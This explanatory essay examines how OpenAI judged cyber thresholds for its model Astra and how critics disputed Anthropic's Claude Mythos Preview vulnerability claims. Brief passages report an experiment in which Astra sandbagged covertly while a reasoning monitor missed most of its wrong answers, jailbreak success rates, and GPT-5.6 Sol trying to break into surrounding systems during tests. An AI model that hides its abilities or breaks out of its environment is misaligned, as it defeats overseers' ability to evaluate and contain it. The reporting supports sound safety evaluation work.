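OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold unless it can rule that out, so "not reached" has to mean "ruled out", and the burden of proof is on whoever says that the model is safe to handle as before. A low score on the company's routine tests can help to rule a level out. A high score leads experts to look more closely, but does not establish that the model has reached the level.

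This is hard to reconcile with another of OpenAI's principles, that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound alone can't show that a model is below a threshold. If testers find that a model solves at least 10% of a set of tasks, its true ability might be 10% or 60%. To conclude that it is below a threshold of 50%, they need some reason to think that better prompts or a larger budget would not add 40 points. OpenAI says that it includes safety margins for this reason, but it doesn't say how large they are. Its final decision is a "holistic judgment", which an outsider can't check.

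Refusals can also make a score too low. In biology, OpenAI adjusts for this by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On one test of 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, which is below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a marker. It refused or only partly answered another 16, and counting those as correct raises its score to 54, or 90%. The adjustment is generous, but Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered in full, and at that rate it would have got about 52 of the 60.

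A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it hid its abilities in the real tests, but it does weaken any future verdict of "not reached" that relies mainly on scores.

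These verdicts should also apply to the model without its safeguards, because a "not reached" verdict that depended on refusals would no longer hold once someone found a way around them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in cybersecurity "even without safeguards in place".

### "Treated as High"

According to Axios, OpenAI was planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution. OpenAI thereby committed to a course of action without claiming that the model had the capability. It explains that it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, "out of an abundance of caution", when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

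The safeguards apply without proof that the model is dangerous, and the developer has to show that it isn't before removing them. Astra's biological verdict works the same way. Astra scored above OpenAI's markers on three of four tests, and two of those three may have been saturated. OpenAI wrote that laboratory trials measuring real uplift might eventually change the conclusion.

The phrase can hide differences in capability between successive models. If GPT-5.3-Codex was classified as High as a precaution and GPT-5.6 Sol was assessed at High, they share a label even though the second model could be far more capable.

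### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described the evaluations as preliminary. Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out describes the evidence, unlike "treated as High", which is about what the company will do. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

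The choice of phrase may have affected how much work stopped. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. It could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. Either reply is defensible, but the framework does not specify whether "cannot rule out" triggers the full halt, and OpenAI was interpreting its own rule under pressure to continue.

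Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used slightly stronger wording, referring to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after its "cannot rule out" statement, the company said that Astra did meet the threshold, so in this case the precaution turned out to be justified.

### "Reached", and the second claim that comes with it

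A verdict of "reached" needs positive evidence, such as the working attacks on the browser and the operating system. OpenAI described the capability as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Its published benchmark results came from the version available through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, not the default version that ordinary customers get.

OpenAI also claimed in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The earlier claim is about absolute capability and this one is about operational risk with safeguards in place, so both can be true. A news report that quotes only the capability claim makes the release look reckless, and quoting only the safeguards claim makes the model sound harmless.

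The two claims need different evidence. For the second, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one did. OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult, and it has other layers of defence, including filters and tighter limits on accounts it considers risky, so 8.5% overstates what a typical attacker would achieve. But because repeated attempts could get past refusals, the case for release depends heavily on those other layers, which the refusal score does not measure.

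OpenAI also had to cover attacks that the model might start without being asked. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A later note in the OpenAI system card warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

In November 2026 OpenAI said it had begun to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that a safety case can rest on: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A verdict of "not reached" corresponds to the first argument. After a verdict of "reached", only the other two are available,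 and the developer must make them about the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI says it now evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, from training to public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, so the company still judges whether it has met its own burden of proof.

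## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, sorted by question

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Its announcement described what the model had done and what might follow if such abilities spread, but cited no threshold from a safety framework. Some critics disputed the model's ability, others its advantage over existing tools, and others the danger to the public. Much of the quarrel arises because critics are addressing different questions, though a few of the disagreements are about facts.

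### What Anthropic claimed and why it limited access

*Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Over a few weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its examples were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

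These are claims about absolute capability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put each program in an isolated environment and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. Separate copies of the model started from different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. The model made almost all the findings without human help after the first prompt.

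Anthropic made a smaller claim about uplift. It said that company engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no comparison group and no count of the engineers who tried and failed.

Anthropic wrote that without safeguards such abilities could make attacks "much more frequent and destructive". It also wrote that the abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but thought the transition might be "tumultuous".

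Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* puts the total at roughly 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

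### How many findings had people checked?

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify, because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and describing the rest would have helped attackers. They published cryptographic hashes of some of the unreleased reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets anyone confirm later that the document existed at the time and has not changed. They promised to publish these reports within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

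Professional contractors had reviewed 198 of the thousands of findings. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. The number of reviews is a minor problem, since 198 cases give a margin of error of only four or five percentage points. A bigger problem is that the 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the contractors the findings it thought most severe first. Its estimate of "over a thousand" further critical flaws assumed that contractors would confirm the unreviewed findings at the same rate.

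Anthropic later reported that reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The 62.4% is well below the comparable 89%, even though this test was easier, since a flaw that the model called critical and the reviewers called high still passed. Anthropic projected from these rates that it had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source software. The claim of "thousands" therefore holds, although more than a third of the high or critical ratings were not deserved.

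Beaumont, the British researcher who had also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, looked instead for confirmation from national cyber agencies. He wrote that they normally tell organisations to patch when a high-impact flaw appears, but were publishing next to nothing after the Mythos announcement. This was a reasonable check, but the lack of advice was weak evidence so early on. Under Anthropic's own rules, a flaw it reported on the day of the announcement could have stayed secret until 20 August. Software makers were also confirming findings in bulk by then or soon after. Mozilla, for example, wrote that its Firefox 150 browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified.

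### The conditions of the tests

The most quoted number in the announcement is 181, the number of times Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, into working exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview's result came from a rerun of the same experiment. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 900 attempts, the success rate rose from under 1% to between 20% and 60%.

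The model was given the flaws in that test, so the 181 measures how well it exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version of the browser. The target was also only one component, the browser's engine. A modern browser surrounds its engine with a sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and an attacker who controls the engine still has to get through it. Carlini and colleagues described one case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. One case shows that such an escape is possible, but not how often the model would succeed.

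Under these conditions, the 181 exploits are not equivalent to 181 ways into people's computers. The conditions matter much less when comparing the two models, because Opus 4.6 was tested on the same engine and the same flaws. The same caution applies to AISI's results, which came from simulated networks with no defenders.

Anthropic also reported that it thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and that Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

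### Small open models and the same flaws

The most widely spread objection came from Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. His team gave flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic's model had found and exploited by itself to take complete control of a server. The smallest of the eight cost $0.11 per million tokens. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier and popular commentators such as Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited the result.

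The central issue is what the models were given. Fort's team gave the model only the function that contained the flaw, explained its place in the larger program, and asked for a security assessment in a single message, without tools. Some prompts also hinted at the type of error to consider. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and an instruction to find a flaw.

The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the full problem, and another classified the code as sound. The model that did best on OpenBSD failed a simple test of tracing data through a short program. Fort calls this "jagged", meaning that a model's rank on one security task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

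Two days after publication he added a test that a reader had suggested, in which six models each examined the repaired FreeBSD function three times. In 12 of the 18 tries, they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. Commenters on the LessWrong thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* seized on this result. One argued that spotting a flaw in an isolated function is like telling a needle from a single straw, which is far easier than finding it in a haystack.

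In a search, false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions to examine and ten of them contain a flaw. A model that catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions will report 670 problems, and somebody has to read the 660 that aren't real. Repaired code is an unusually hard case, though, because it still looks much like the flawed version, so the false alarm rate on ordinary functions is probably lower. At 5% there would be about 50 false alarms, and one report in six would be real, which a team could handle.

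One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on either version of the function. But three correct answers are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 63%, so this is only weak evidence for Fort's case.

Fort does not claim that small models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish, and he thinks Mythos Preview stands out at exploitation. None of his models produced the method Mythos Preview had used to fit a long attack into a small space, though several proposed alternatives that he found plausible but did not test. He argues that success depends mostly on the system around the model, which selects the code to examine and filters out false alarms. AISLE's record is better evidence for this than the small-model test. Since mid-2025 it had found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, using a range of models.

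This is an argument about uplift, which depends on who is using the model. A firm that already has AISLE's system and staff might gain little from Mythos Preview at the finding stage. The Anthropic engineers who asked for an exploit before going to bed had no such system, and Anthropic's own scaffold was simple. If a skilled team can get from a small model and a year of engineering what a beginner can get from a large model and a one-paragraph prompt, the large model adds very little to what the team can do but provides nearly all of what the beginner can do.

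### One finding in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data that has more than twenty billion installations, by his count. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but ended up receiving a report from someone who ran the scan for him. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in 178,000 lines of code. After a few hours of review, his security team judged only one to be a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

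Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found problems of a higher order than those earlier tools had found.

The comparison with earlier tools makes this a verdict about uplift over an unusually high baseline. Over the previous eight to ten months, the AI products AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. A later tool can find only the flaws that remain. If a program began with 30 flaws that a good AI tool could find, and earlier tools had removed 25, even a perfect scanner would find only five. A reader who compared five with 25 would wrongly conclude that the best tool was the worst. Stenberg himself noted that the first tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones.

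His verdict is therefore sound for curl in May 2026, but it is weak evidence about projects that nobody has scanned. He added that such projects would probably find a huge number of flaws with Mythos or many of the other new models, and that Mythos might be much better on other code.

The count also depended on one scan, run by one person with settings that Stenberg did not choose. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, found in a community effort that followed the Mythos finding. One of them was 25 years old, so it was already in the code in May. If all 18 were there then, the Mythos scan missed at least 17. That would make it a poor measure of how many flaws curl had left, and a single pass with Mythos no substitute for many people searching with ordinary models.

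### The cost and use of the OpenBSD flaw

Marcus Hutchins, the British malware analyst who stopped the WannaCry outbreak, criticised the OpenBSD example. Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) reports his view that the flaw was of a type that normally crashes a system without giving the attacker control of it, and that finding one for under $20,000 was no great achievement. Beaumont, summarising Hutchins, said more than 99% of such flaws never lead to control, and joked about spending $20,000 of investors' money to find a crash.

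Hutchins is right about the type of flaw, which Anthropic had also described as a way to crash any OpenBSD machine remotely. Crashes can do real damage, since firewalls run on OpenBSD and an attacker could repeat the attack, but they don't help a criminal who wants to steal data or lock files. In the risk formula, D would be small for most victims. The objection does not apply to the FreeBSD flaw or the Linux chain, both of which gave complete control. The critics also disagreed about the flagship example, which was OpenBSD for Hutchins and Beaumont and FreeBSD for Fort.

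The thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, or about $20 each, and also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings, each cost about $500. Carlini and colleagues noted that the run that found the crash cost less than $50 but warned against quoting that figure, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The $20,000 and $500 figures are both correct, but for different questions. The $500 figure counts all the findings, so it suits an attacker who wants any flaw in OpenBSD. An attacker who needs this particular flaw should use the expected cost per success, c/p, which is $20 divided by one in a thousand, or $20,000. That estimate is very loose because it rests on a single success, and its 95% interval runs from about $3,600 to nearly $800,000. The critics' figure of $20,000 is fairer for judging the showcased flaw, because Anthropic itself described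 that flaw as the most critical one the search found.

Hutchins also suspected that the price of tokens did not reflect the cost of the computing. Any gap between the two matters for Anthropic's accounts and for forecasts of future prices, but an attacker cares about the current price.

His main argument was that flaws persist because nobody pays people enough to look for them, and that a new tool does not change that. Project Glasswing did change it for a time, since its $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one. But the credits pay for finding flaws, and the volunteers who maintain free software still have to repair them.

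Finally, he noted that attackers prefer phishing and other ways of tricking people to sophisticated technical attacks. If a fifth of break-ins began with a software flaw and a new model doubled the number of those break-ins, the total would rise by a fifth. That would be serious for the victims, but much less than "doubled" suggests. The estimate assumes that criminals keep their present habits when one method becomes easier. But only a few weeks later, Google reported that criminals had been preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to build.

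### What practitioners told Reuters

The Reuters article of 20 May 2026 opened by calling early fears about Mythos overstated, but the people it quoted were making several different points. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the political reaction went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to real attacks. He accepted the claim about capability but questioned the one about harm, and he was right that in May the link between the two had not been established.

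An unnamed researcher with early access told Vicens that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking the findings, deciding which mattered, and fixing the bugs without breaking anything. The researcher also said that Mythos found more bugs with a weaker prompt than earlier models did, which lowered the barrier to entry.

The first remark is no reassurance, because a shortage of people to repair flaws limits defenders but not attackers. If a company's tools report 200 flaws a month and it can fix only 50, extra findings from the model help it little, while an attacker with the same model needs only one of the 150 left unfixed. The second remark is about uplift for people with less skill, and it fits both Anthropic's anecdote and its minimal scaffold.

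Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, praised the model's speed and said it helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. He compared it to a Formula One car, which someone used to a bicycle might manage to drive in a straight line but could not race. Cisco was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so Grieco was not neutral, but his comparison is evidence against the idea that any beginner could use the model to its full capability.

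None of them contradicted Anthropic on harm, because Anthropic was warning about what would happen if such models spread, and in May only selected organisations had Mythos Preview.

### Epoch AI's review

In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index of hacking ability. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that went to Glasswing partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

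The two intervals overlap. If their errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Mythos Preview was really further ahead would be a little under 90%. Epoch AI describes Mythos Preview as much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation, and individual benchmarks support this more strongly than the index does.

"Seven months ahead" is a measure of absolute capability relative to the past trend in AI, but it also gives a rough idea of what withholding the model could achieve. If the trend held, another developer would reach the same level by about November 2026, so restricting access would give defenders at most seven months, and less if a rival was also ahead of the trend.

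Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it used public records to count the High and Critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 2.4 and 3.6 times the baseline. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview to partners and a great deal of new funding. The number of flaws found equals the amount spent on looking divided by the cost of finding each one, so a rise to 3.6 times could come from a model that finds flaws at the old cost while organisations spend 3.6 times as much, or from one that halves the cost while they spend 1.8 times as much. The records cannot separate these explanations, and there was no control group of similar organisations that had the money without the model.

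Anthropic's own tests offer a partial check, because they gave each model the same number of attempts.

| Test | Skill | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in Firefox's engine, several hundred attempts | Exploiting | 2 working exploits | 181 |
| One run from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source code | Finding a way to crash the program | About 250 to 275 basic crashes | 595 |
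| The same 7,000 runs | Taking full control | None | 10 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is about ninetyfold in exploitation and a little over twofold in causing crashes. The lead in crashes may vanish on a fixed budget. Fort put the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6, and if each run also cost several times as much, the older model would have produced more crashes per dollar. Repeated runs of the cheaper model would find many of the same crashes again, though, so this calculation overstates its yield. The evidence fits Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation and an advance of unknown size in discovery, where its benefits may have been mostly fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter.

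Partners reported similar findings. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but saw no new classes of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were struck by how it combined several minor bugs into one serious attack. Palo Alto Networks also claimed to have done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it used several leading models, including OpenAI's. Epoch AI cautions that these organisations received free credits.

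It ended by predicting that wide release would probably force much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This claim about operational risk is a reasonable guess if attackers adopt the models quickly, but a benchmark index can't establish it.

### Two versions and tests that ran out

Epoch AI also explains why informed people could disagree about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had measured only the early version, an internal checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger version released to partners in April. Their conclusion circulated as a statement about "Mythos" and was corrected only when testers such as AISI reported on the April version. Some of the praise has the same problem, since Mozilla's 271 fixes also came from an early version.

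Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, so they could not show how far apart the models were. The gap appeared on newer benchmarks that were less saturated, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The highest possible score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of exploit that counts as a success. If the share is 65%, the 157 successes reported for Mythos Preview are 27% of the possible total instead of 17% of all the flaws, and GPT-5.5's 120 are 21% instead of 13%. ExploitGym also runs with standard security protections switched off, while ExploitBench leaves them on, so a reader comparing scores across the two could mistake a difference in protections for a difference in skill.

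### What is left to disagree about

Several of the loudest contradictions disappear once each statement goes with its own question.

| Statement | Apparent contradiction | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds and exploits unknown flaws unaided (Anthropic) | Small open models recognised the same flaws (Fort) | The small models received the flawed function, and nobody asked them to search a whole program or had them build a working attack |
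| The model is a leap in hacking ability (Anthropic) | It found one minor flaw in curl (Stenberg) | The leap was mostly in exploiting, and other AI tools had already searched curl |
| It is well ahead of GPT-5.5 (Epoch AI) | The two score about the same | The second comparison used the early version or saturated tests |
| The fallout could be severe (Anthropic) | Fears of a surge in hacking are overstated (Reuters) | The warning was about abilities that had spread, and in May few people had the model |

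Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone's terms were perfectly clear. They concern how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for the same money, whether a cheap model in a good system could match it from start to finish, how much it would help a real attacker, and whether the head start reduced harm.

Later evidence from curl is suggestive on the first question but doesn't settle it. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner service, reported a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a web protocol. Curl's maintainers rated the flaw high in severity, one of very few in recent years. In his post *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg judged the chance of a successful attack slim and expected most attempts to cause only a crash. The Mythos scan in May had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory errors, so if the flaw was there at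 the time, the scan missed it.

In November, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 others as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 were real problems, and the dispute was over whether to call them vulnerabilities. By then the maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as one. Stenberg does not know which model the scanner uses, so neither the September success nor the November reports can be attributed to Mythos Preview.

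The further evidence on the second question all comes from AISLE itself. *System Over Model* describes running a scanning pipeline with six models on known flaws and their repaired versions, which is closer to a real search than the isolated function was. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, and five for AISLE to one for Anthropic in an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption software. These counts support Fort's view that a good system can compete at finding flaws. They are weak evidence about models, because neither company has to reveal how much it spent and Anthropic may have been looking mainly elsewhere. Fort's original claim was about small models, and the counts can't confirm it unless small models found the flaws.

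Nobody in this dispute reported a trial like RAND's, comparing attackers, or stand-ins for them, working with and without Mythos Preview. The evidence on the third question therefore still goes no further than Anthropic's anecdote.

The evidence since June is strongest on a point that hardly anyone disputed, the unnamed researcher's complaint to Reuters about the flood of findings. The complaint has proved right, at least for curl. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed curl vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in the preceding few months had involved AI. He finds most of them accurate but much too long. The maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. On 26 October they began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that others could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to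 exploit those flaws, so more capable tools used by people who wanted to help have made curl a little easier to attack in one respect.

On the last question, about the head start, Anthropic was right that the abilities would not stay exclusive for long. It released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and by September OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity, about two months sooner than Epoch AI's trend would suggest for a model at Mythos Preview's level. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access, which let qualifying security professionals apply for its most capable models with fewer restrictions. The defenders' lead had lasted about five months. How much harm it prevented depends on how many of the thousands of flaws they repaired in that time, and curl's experience suggests that repairs were far slower than discoveries.
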